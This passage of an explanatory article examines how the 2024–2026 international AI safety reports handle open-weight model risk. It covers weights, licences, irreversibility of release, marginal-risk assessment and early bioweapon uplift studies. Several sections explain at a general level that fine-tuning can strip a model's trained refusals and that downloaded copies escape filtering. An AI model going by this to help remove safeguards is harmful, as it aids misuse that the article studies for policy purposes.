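# Open-weight model risk in the international scientific AI safety assessments, 2024–2026

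## What the assessments are and what releasing model weights means

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model remotely. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and change it. These are called open-weight models. People in AI policy disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Publication gives researchers and small companies a tool they could not afford to build, but it also gives criminals that tool, and nobody can take it back afterwards.

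Since 2024, the series now called the International AI Safety Report has given governments a shared scientific reference on open-weight model risk and other AI safety questions. A group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it. In July 2026, a United Nations panel published its own first report.

### The mandate and the people

The series originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023), the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day. Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The experts were to summarise existing research without producing new material, identify where more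 research was needed, and make no recommendations on policy or regulation.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but no government approves the wording of the AI reports. The UK government's rules of 1 February 2024 (*International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024) give the Chair the final decision on the scope, the writers and the text.

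Under the rules, a writing group drafts the chapters with guidance from senior advisers, whom the Chair also appoints. Most of the writers are academics and researchers at independent institutes. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. A secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It is based at Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and staff of Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, work alongside it.

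### The documents and their dates

According to Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, 75 experts were behind the first document, the Interim Report. It was released on 17 May 2024, according to Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*. Bengio's own account gives the date as 22 May, when the report was delivered at the Seoul summit.

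The first full edition, the 2025 Report, came out on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government's accompanying page, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. That page mentions 100 experts, and Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gives the exact figure of 96. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and Bengio added a note on two later developments, strong test results for OpenAI's model o3 and the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

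A yearly report soon proved too slow, so Bengio, Clare and colleagues (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) introduced shorter Key Updates between editions. The first covered capabilities and risks, and the second covered safeguards and risk management (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). They are dated 15 October and 25 November 2025 (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025, and *Second key update*, 2025; PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

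*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition (the 2026 Report). It was published on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The last document in the table is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which the United Nations (2026) announced on 1 July. Bengio co-chairs this panel, a separate body, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

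| Date | Document | Experts | Evidence cut-off, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim Report | 75 | – |
| 29 January 2025 | 2025 Report | 96 | Writing ended 5 December 2024 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | – | – |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | More than 100 for the series as a whole | – |
| 3 February 2026 | 2026 Report | Over 100 | Evidence published before December 2025 |
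| 1 July 2026 | UN Preliminary Report | 40 | "At the time of publication", no fixed date |

The cut-offs matter because the field moves fast. In February 2026, the newest evidence in the text was already two months old, and the studies behind it had usually tested even older models.

### What the wording can show about consensus

The 2024 rules required the writers to state clearly where experts agreed and to acknowledge where and why they disagreed. Because the field moves quickly, the rules allowed sources that had not been peer reviewed, but only if they were of high quality. If the panel could not agree, the Chair decided, and members who still objected could have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

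Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only member to record a differing view in the Interim Report. He found its general tone excessively negative and asked for more on societal impacts and human rights in later editions. Neither point concerned open models. The same rules covered the 2025 Report, whose table of contents lists no differing views.

The documents do not support reading that silence as agreement by thirty governments, or even by their nominees. Both carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, of any particular contributor or of any supporting government. In both, the contributors write that they continue to disagree on questions "minor and major". The 2026 edition describes the panel's part as "technical feedback only". The UN panel makes a somewhat stronger claim, that its report represents a "broad consensus" of its members, though none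 of them has to endorse every point.

When the writers state that experts agree on something, they are giving their own judgement of the literature, and a large and varied group of reviewers had the chance to challenge that judgement. This is good evidence that the view is respectable and widely held, but poor evidence of how widely, because the rules don't provide for a vote or a survey of the contributors. Some of the writers have also taken part in the debate they summarise. For example, the scale of release options in the 2025 Report is adapted from a 2024 paper led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who was in the writing group.

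The assessments' independence also needs qualifying. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced it. But government nominees commented on every full draft. Bengio excluded private-sector input from the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest, then opened the next edition to industry reviewers, including Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models; Hugging Face, which hosts such models for download; and Anthropic, which does not release its weights. These reviewers could argue for changes but not impose them. The UK government's claim is true in the sense that neither industry nor governments had the power to decide the content, but it is doubtful that their comments had no effect on the text.

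The editions are also hard to compare, partly because the writing group changed each time. The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than its predecessor, since it concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the first two panels but is missing from the list of nominating countries in 2026. A sentence about open-weight models may therefore differ between editions because the evidence, the remit or the writers changed, and readers can tell which only by checking the research cited for it.

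### Weights, licences and fine-tuning

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one of these connections. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on its task. The 2025 Report includes an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini cost $191 million. Anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the trained model without paying to train it again.

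An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its training data and code may remain secret, and its licence may forbid certain uses. An open source model has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts have not agreed on which components besides the weights a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. Llama 3 is open-weight. GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, is fully open, with weights, data and code available without restrictions on use. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, falls between the two because its data and code are available but its licence restricts what people may do with it. Such restrictions have only legal force, so they may deter a company with lawyers and assets, but a criminal can ignore them.

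"Closed model" usually means any model whose weights stay with the developer, whether no outsider can use it or millions of people use it through an app. The 2025 Report is stricter, reserving "fully closed" for models used only internally and classing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the public could use through ChatGPT, as partially open. For controlling misuse, the most important distinction is whether anyone outside the developer has the weights. The Report likewise attributes many of the risks of open release to the weights themselves, while the full benefits of openness also require data, code and documentation.

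Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Speakers of a minority language can fine-tune a model on texts in that language, and a hospital can fine-tune one to write medical notes. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, which is much of the appeal of open weights, but it works equally well for harmful purposes.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Whether a safeguard remains after someone downloads the model depends on where it is implemented. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as filters that check the user's question or the model's answer. The developer's staff and software provide others while the service runs, for example by watching accounts for signs of misuse.

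### Why a release cannot be undone

When someone uses a closed model, their request goes over the internet to computers the developer controls, which send back the answer. The developer can log the exchange, filter both the request and the answer, notice a suspicious series of questions and close the account. If testers find a flaw, the developer can fix it for every user by replacing the model on the server.

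When someone downloads a model's weights, the developer first loses the ability to monitor how that copy is used. The copy runs on the user's own machine or a rented one, and the developer receives no record of the requests. The machine doesn't even need an internet connection.

Once the weights are released, the developer also can't enforce filtering, because a user who has the weights and the code to run the model can leave out any filter that runs as a separate program. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download. But users can change the weights, and fine-tuning on examples of compliant answers can erode the refusals. The 2025 Report describes technical restrictions on fine-tuning as infeasible for open-weight models.

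Patching fails because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy. Many others will keep it through inattention, or because they have built a product on it and do not want to retest everything.

Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which stops casual users who want an easy way to cause harm, but people who already have copies can keep them and make more. A company that offers a downloaded model as an online service can still monitor and filter its own customers' use, but the developer has no say in how it does so.

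The 2025 Report illustrates the problem with Llama 3.1 405B, which its writers describe as small enough for a USB stick. The arithmetic bears them out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model, gives its size as 405 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. At 16 bits, a common format, each weight takes two bytes:

405 billion weights × 2 bytes per weight = 810 billion bytes, or 810 GB

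The model's 810 GB file fits on a 1 TB USB stick, such as one Kingston sells, but not on the smaller sticks that most people own. Users can shrink the file to 405 GB by rounding the weights to one byte each, or to about 203 GB at half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality. Sending the full 810 GB over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little under two hours.

Copying a model is much easier than running it. NVIDIA says Llama 3.1 405B fits on a single server with eight of its H200 chips, which is data-centre equipment. The USB example is therefore weak evidence of how many people could use a copy. But hardware is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because people can rent such servers by the hour and smaller models hardly need them. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 GB in the same format, which a good desktop computer can handle.

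A closed model whose weights are leaked or stolen is in the same position as an open one, except that the developer may not know who has it. Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta released it.

Releasing a model's weights is not dangerous in itself, but because a release is irreversible, a mistake can do more harm. If someone discovers a harmful use a year later, the developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. Permanence also has a benefit, since a university that has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the developer later decides about prices, terms or access.

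## May 2024: the Interim Report declines to judge open models overall

The Interim Report runs to 132 pages, and its main passage on open models takes up part of one paragraph. The executive summary does not mention open models. The glossary has an entry for weights but none for open-source or open-weight models. The UK government's press release announcing the report, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), does not mention them either.

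The Interim Report uses the term "open-source" loosely. It defines an open-source release as one in which the developer makes the entire system available, including all the parameters, but its example is Meta's Llama 3, which is an open-weight model. Its example of a closed model is OpenAI's GPT-4. The report's discussion of open-source models is therefore mostly about published weights.

After the definition, the Interim Report says that open-source models have advantages and disadvantages for reducing risk, that scientists are still discussing these, and that it will not go into them in detail. It repeats the point in stronger terms at the end of the main passage.

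### The passage on pages 64 and 65

The passage belongs to a chapter on "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe. The chapter lists seven technical factors. One is how fast systems spread. Developers can put a system in front of millions of people very quickly, so a fault can do harm worldwide before anyone corrects it. Open models are one example of this. Eight of the paragraph's fourteen sentences deal with them, and the last three return to closed systems, citing ChatGPT, which had over 100 million users within two months of its launch.

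The Interim Report first notes that developers have no practical way to withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to have faults or to be useful to criminals.

The next two claims favour openness. The first is that more people, with more varied backgrounds, can examine an open model and find its faults, which improves understanding of risks and possible remedies. Developers or others can then repair the faults and encourage users to update. The second is that more people can customise an open model, and if one version has a flaw, others may not share it. This benefit is less certain than the first, because customised versions start from the same weights and will often inherit the same weaknesses.

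The fourth claim limits both benefits, because neither repair nor customisation can prevent deliberate misuse. A criminal can ignore a fix, and can customise a copy as freely as anyone else. Openness may therefore help with accidents but not with misuse.

The Interim Report also says that the risk of deliberate misuse depends on marginal risk, which it describes as a comparison with available closed models and with other technologies such as internet search, but it does not make that comparison. It calls all these factors relevant to the chance of rapid, widespread and irreversible impacts, then states that it "does not provide an assessment of the overall impacts of open-source models".

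None of the five claims includes a measurement. The claims about irreversibility and the limits of repair follow from how downloading works. The two benefits are presented only as possibilities, and the point about marginal risk is about method. Two experts who completely disagreed about whether Meta should publish its next model could both have agreed with the paragraph.

### The two papers behind it

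The Interim Report cites two papers for all five claims. It cites reference 639 for irreversibility and for the point that repair and customisation cannot stop misuse, and reference 640 for the two benefits and for marginal risk.

Reference 639 is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and its partners. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and, so far, for most AI, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. They worry about models they expected soon, some of which might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argue that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first, though release might become safe later as society grows more resilient. In the meantime,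 they recommend staged releases and controlled access for researchers and auditors.

Much of the argument turns on whether AI models resemble ordinary software. Publishing the code of an ordinary program tends to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to tip towards attackers as models become more capable, and they give four reasons:

- Attackers can disable a model's safeguards, and may be able to add dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it.
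- With the model in hand, attackers can learn of weaknesses that they could not easily have discovered from outside.
- Finding flaws in a model takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple way to fix them.
- Nobody can ensure that fixes reach the products that other people have built on the model.

This is a reasoned forecast, and its claims about how release works are better supported than its claims about what future models will be able to do.

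Reference 640 is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They put more weight on the benefits of openness, including innovation, competition and transparency, and they argue that anyone assessing an open model should ask how much danger it adds to what already exists. They found existing research insufficient to answer that question for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

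This pairing is less balanced than it looks. The passage takes its warnings from one camp and its reassurance from the other, but leaves out their answers to each other. Seger and colleagues' third and fourth reasons, which it omits, are direct objections to the claim that more people looking at a model will lead to better models. The passage also omits their first reason, that someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The writers knew that fine-tuning could do this, because the next paragraph cites a study on removing GPT-4's protections by fine-tuning to show how easily users can get round safeguards. But GPT-4 is a closed model, and they did not extend the point to open ones. The omission of the first reason is the most serious, since the safeguards a company can maintain are a large part of the case for keeping a capable model closed.

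Six people who worked on reference 640 also contributed to the Interim Report: Bommasani and Shayne Longpre as writers, and Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Dawn Song as senior advisers. No author of reference 639 contributed, although the secretariat thanked the Centre for the Governance of AI for its comments. The overlap may help explain why marginal risk became the test for misuse, but it is weak evidence of bias. The two groups were in contact, and in reference 639 Seger and colleagues had thanked Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, who co-wrote reference 640, for feedback.

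### Open models in the other chapters

Elsewhere, the Interim Report mentions open models only in passing, mostly in its chapter on testing. It notes that AI researchers have historically benefited from open methods, models and data, while companies were increasingly keeping their best systems private. Without access to a model's parameters, researchers find it hard to probe it for weaknesses, study its inner workings or fine-tune it. This is an argument for openness, but the report also mentions that independent researchers could get the same benefit by working with full access to a model inside a secured environment designed to prevent leaks. It adds that developers rarely disclose the full details of how they built a model, even an open-source one, so published weights do not guarantee transparency about training.

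Other chapters of the Interim Report include a section on the "AI divide", the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, and another on the market power of the few companies able to build leading models. Neither section discusses open release, although its advocates often present it as a remedy for both problems. Seger and colleagues treat the wider distribution of control over AI as one of the three main arguments for open release.

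The Interim Report's discussion of technical safeguards has a similar gap. It describes "unlearning", a family of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Ideally, the report says, the knowledge should stay removed even after small amounts of fine-tuning, but current methods often fail to remove it robustly. The report does not mention that unlearning matters far more for open-weight models, because users can switch off the safeguards around the model, than for closed models, where it is one of several layers of protection.

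### What the writers found on misuse

If the danger of an open model depends on what it adds, the Interim Report's findings on misuse should indicate how dangerous open models were in May 2024. The most relevant findings concern biological weapons and cyberattacks.

On biology, the Interim Report found no strong evidence that the AI systems of the time posed a risk. The few available studies did not clearly show uplift, an improvement over what people could do with the internet alone. These systems could supply scientific knowledge and laboratory protocols, but much of that information was already easy to find. An attacker would also have to produce the agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, which had historically taken specialised, hands-on skill. No study had tested whether AI helped with the laboratory work.

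The Interim Report found "no clear evidence" of uplift, but it did not conclude that there was none. It called the evidence mixed and the methods immature, and it judged future large-scale threats hard to rule out. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse at all, for lack of scientific work.

The Interim Report found no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated tasks in cyberattacks. Researchers had shown that models could hack a highly insecure website on their own. In one set-up, a novice gave a model textbooks, security information and a target, and the model found a working attack by trial and error. Models still failed at operations that required many steps and longer planning. The report predicted that AI would reduce the cost and expertise needed for attacks, but noted that it could also cut the time defenders spend finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

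Later evidence, much of it from 2025, has superseded both findings. They describe the models of early 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and do not indicate what current models can do.

At the time, the findings had a fairly clear implication for open models, though the Interim Report did not draw it. If the best closed systems gave a would-be attacker no demonstrated advantage over a search engine, nobody could show that an open model of similar ability would add much to these two dangers. The Interim Report also said that users could get round the safeguards on existing models relatively easily. This narrowed the gap between open and closed models further, but the report did not draw that inference either.

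The Interim Report itself contains some of the justification for not judging open models overall. It noted that users and researchers often discover new ways to get more out of a model after it is deployed. Many such techniques, applied after training and at low cost, had raised scores on a given benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and in some cases by more than a twentyfold increase would have. People can apply techniques like these to weights they downloaded years earlier. A finding of no clear uplift in May 2024 therefore applied only to the ways people then knew how to use those models, whereas a decision to release the weights was permanent.

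The implication was also limited to biology and sophisticated cyberattacks. The Interim Report described other kinds of misuse as much better documented, including scams, fake pornography of real people and child sexual abuse images. It did not distinguish between open and closed models for these harms, so readers could not tell whether open release was making them worse.

### Time, evidence or disagreement

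There are three obvious explanations for the brevity: the writers ran out of time, they lacked evidence, or they could not agree.

The chair's note gives some support to the first explanation. Bengio wrote that the short time available had forced difficult decisions about scope, "leaving many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". The experts had about six months from the Bletchley summit. But he did not apply this explanation to open models specifically. He named two topics for fuller treatment in the next edition, the AI divide and the environment, but only as examples, so the absence of open models shows little either way.

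Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the short discussion of open models, though a better one for the lack of an overall judgement. The Interim Report cited a lack of research when it left out chemical and nuclear risks, but it gave no such reason for saying little about open models. Its reference list included two long papers on open models, which had more than enough material for a fuller discussion. However, the literature did not provide a measurement of marginal risk.

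The Interim Report's early disclaimer mentions "ongoing discussions in the scientific community", which suggests that disagreement kept its treatment of open models short. Yet disagreement did not keep other subjects short. The report spent about three pages on the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, a risk it described as highly contentious, and set out the opposing views.

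The page headed "Differing views" contains no dispute over open models either. Its only entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, who feared that the report's negative tone would weaken its effect on policymakers. He also noted gaps in coverage and wanted later editions to address topics including the effects of generative AI on education and democratic processes, and the range of possible regulation. Members may have argued about open models earlier, but if so, the final wording was neutral enough that nobody objected in print.

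The Interim Report's remit is a fourth explanation, and it accounts for the refusal to judge open models overall better than the other three. The executive summary states that the report does not aim to assess all the possible effects of AI on society, including its many potential benefits, and nobody can judge the overall impact of open models without weighing their benefits. The remit did not prevent a longer discussion of the risks, however. Lack of time is still the most likely reason that discussion is short, though the chair's note supports this only in general terms.

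## 2024: marginal risk becomes the agreed way to judge a release

The Interim Report named marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, as the test for deliberate misuse of open models but did not apply it. In January 2025, the 2025 Report stated that since the Interim Report "high-level consensus has emerged" in favour of judging the risks of openness this way.

The writers cited references 901, 909 and 910 for the consensus and reference 911 for the definition. The Interim Report of May 2024 had already included a sentence on marginal risk, supported only by reference 911. Eight months later, the writers presented the idea as a widely shared view.

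### How wide the agreement was

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, which shares some authors with reference 911, made the case as early as December 2023. (A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step method. Others soon took it up. For example, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of an expert meeting called the Columbia Convening, summarizes the steps.

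*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024, reference 901) provides the broadest evidence of agreement. It is a report to the US president from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It found that commenters "generally agreed" with a marginal approach, and it quotes 17 of them in a footnote, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

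The 17 comments came from a wide range of commenters but make up about 5% of the total, and NTIA does not say how many commenters disagreed. Several of the 17 came from companies or trade groups with a commercial interest in light regulation. One came from Bommasani and his co-authors, and the Johns Hopkins comment credits Kapoor's paper. The commenters also wanted different things from the test. Databricks, a software company, concluded that developers should be free to publish weights even for frontier models, while Johns Hopkins is quoted only as saying that it is important to consider marginal risk.

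Reference 909, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), comes from a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, held in Italy in late April 2024. Eighteen participants signed it, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face. It lists seven points of "emerging consensus", and the fourth is that release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits. The signatories add that they can speak only for themselves.

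Reference 910 is a report by Elizabeth Seger and a co-author, published by the British think tank Demos with Mozilla. It drew on an expert workshop in June 2024, according to *Open Horizons*, a web page by OpenMined, which took part.

These works are not independent, because Seger co-wrote both 909 and 910, and Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron co-wrote both 909 and 911. But Seger had led the 2023 paper that warned against open release of highly capable models, so her support shows that the idea had reached people cautious about open release, which makes the consensus more credible.

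Much of the agreement had formed before the Interim Report came out in May 2024, which is earlier than the 2025 Report's wording implies. NTIA's consultation opened in February and the Carnegie meeting took place in April. The documents recording the agreement followed in the summer. The series' stronger wording reflects new evidence about expert opinion rather than new measurements of how much harm open models do.

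The agreement is "high-level" because Bateman and colleagues leave open which baseline to use and how to estimate the risk. They also describe how much risk to accept as a value judgement. They find no compelling evidence that any major company has released an open model it clearly should have withheld, though they call this judgement tentative. For some frontier models, they recommend "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages, before the developer publishes the weights.

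Others put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy would work. Supporters of this view and supporters of precaution can both agree to judge releases by marginal risk, but they will still disagree about a model whose marginal risk nobody has measured. In 2024, nobody had measured it for most models and most threats.

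### The method in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the way computer security specialists list what might go wrong and who might cause it. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Name the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and means.
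2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails tailored to their victims long before chatbots could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences. These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as penalties for distributing abuse images.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little, and an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that lets anyone make sexual images of a particular person adds more.
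5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. They may be able to build new defences, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers and defenders already had the same tools for this, some of them free, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. Closed models were not obviously safer, because honest security staff also look for flaws, and a developer watching its users would struggle to tell them from attackers.

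They judged the marginal risk low. In the sixth step, they stated that this assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. The finding is from February 2024 and covers only this kind of cyber misuse. They noted that writing malicious software needs its own analysis, and that researchers often lump such threats together.

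They applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people and reached the opposite conclusion, that open models already posed considerable marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the six studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough on their own to demonstrate added risk. The lack of such a demonstration does not establish that the added risk is low.

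The method's inventors acknowledge other limits. The method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It can also show that developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it gives them no reason to do so.

The biggest practical problem with marginal risk assessment is that few people have done it. The 2025 Report found that most research at the time did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. NTIA had called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *Beyond the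 Binary* (2026) reports that developers and governments have no commonly adopted standards for when to release advanced models openly.

### What to compare a release with

The answer to "how much risk does this release add?" depends on the baseline, the situation with which the analyst compares it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 50 hours to complete some harmful task with a new open-weight model:

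| Baseline | Hours the task takes | Hours the new open model saves |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 100 | 50 |
| Closed model with working safeguards | 90 | 40 |
| Earlier open model | 60 | 10 |

Releasing the same model looks serious in the first row and minor in the last. The second row also depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If attackers can easily trick the closed model into helping, the task might take them 55 hours, and the open release would save them only five. Kapoor and colleagues make this point when they warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer.

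The 2025 Report defines marginal risk in two ways. Its main text defines it as the risk that open release adds, while its list of key terms defines it as the risk that a model adds compared with "a relevant baseline", such as existing non-AI technology. A closed model can therefore have a high marginal risk under the second definition, but the first applies only once someone considers publishing the model's weights.

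NTIA uses a stricter test than either. It counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than for closed models, greater than for other technology (including smaller AI models), and greater than for open models already in circulation. In the invented example, only the last ten hours would clearly meet all three conditions.

The third condition makes sense because nobody can withdraw the earlier open model, so restricting the new one can prevent only the risk it adds. But the condition also means that every past release, including any that was a mistake, makes the next one look safer. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

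NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the weights are public. Its partial solution was to test the best closed models, which give an early indication of what open models will be able to do, and to track how far behind the open models are. NTIA found the evidence available in July 2024 insufficient to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

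### The first uplift studies

The 2025 Report notes that researchers often call studies of marginal risk "uplift studies". Two early ones, both published around the end of January 2024, were about biological weapons.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether access to a language model made plans for biological attacks more viable. In the main comparison, twelve teams of three people played attackers and wrote plans for four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model. Teams had up to seven weeks and 80 hours per person, and experts then scored how viable the plans were. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. Because only four teams worked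 without one, the study could have detected only a large effect.

OpenAI's study, by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the researchers scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

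These results are weak evidence of a small effect at most, and they do not show that the effect was zero. A gain of nearly one point out of ten could be real and still fail a significance test in groups this small. Kapoor and colleagues accurately reported that, in both studies, access to language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet. The 2025 Report makes similarly cautious claims about chatbots from 2023. NTIA went further in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its July report, writing that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over public sources on these tasks. The footnote to that sentence cites no supporting study, only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA called the comparison unclear.

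Both experiments tested whether AI helps at all, using the internet as the baseline. Neither compared an open model with a closed one. Even when such a study finds that AI helps, researchers still need to find out how much of that help closed models with safeguards would have provided anyway.

The OpenAI study is more relevant to open release than its title suggests, because the experts given access to GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. This put them in roughly the same position as someone who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. GPT-4 was also more capable than the open-weight models of the time, so the result gave some reassurance about those models.

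This was limited reassurance, because the participants worked only with information and did not have to make anything in a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that information might not be an attacker's main obstacle. Studies from 2025 onwards have replaced both results as a guide to what current models can do.

### Where the added harm was already documented

While the biological studies were finding little, open image models were already doing harm. According to the 2025 Report, several studies had shown that openly releasing models such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased the creation of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. The report cites two 2023 works, one by the analysis company Graphika and one by the child-protection group Thorn with the Stanford Internet Observatory. Its chapter on open weights does not give the size of the increase.

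People were making fake sexual images with Photoshop long before these models existed, so the baseline was not zero. Kapoor and colleagues mention an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram, based on older techniques, that people had used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made producing such images easier and more precise. Someone can fine-tune a model to produce images of a particular person and share the tuned model, which people with no technical skill can then use.

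Open image generators also posed more risk than closed ones, because a closed model's developer can block requests for sexual images, while users of an open model can easily get round the block. Many image models run on a laptop or even a phone, so limiting access to hardware would not help. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but they thought platforms could act against models tailored to make sexual images and against the distribution of the images themselves.

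NTIA reached the same conclusion about marginal risk, finding that the volume and speed of image production raised the risk above that of both closed models and older technology. It applied the method's third step, which considers existing defences, and reasoned that a flood of new images could overwhelm the platforms' moderators and the police, who have to examine every report.

However, this case does not fit NTIA's own conditions well. The agency's report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and its second condition excludes risks that smaller models pose equally. Yet the report states that people make these images with open models well below 10 billion parameters. A rule restricting only the largest models' weights would therefore not have covered the best-documented harm from open release.

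Abuse imagery is much easier to study than biological attacks, because victims, platforms and police encounter the images, while biological attacks are rare and researchers have to rely on simulated planning. The contrast between them therefore does not show that open image models are more dangerous in general than open language models, and the worst biological outcome would be far more severe. The abuse imagery case also shows that the marginal test can count against a release, since two groups that generally favoured openness applied it and found real added harm.

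### The "boiling frog" problem

The 2025 Report endorses marginal risk but adds an objection to it, citing Seger's Demos report. If each new model adds only a little risk compared with the technology that already exists, developers can justify every release, while the total rises to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The writers call this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. (Bateman and colleagues use the same image for a broader worry, that AI's influence on society could grow too gradually for decision-makers to respond.)

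A worked example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each release raises the risk of some harm by 5% compared with the situation just before it. After twenty releases, the risk is:

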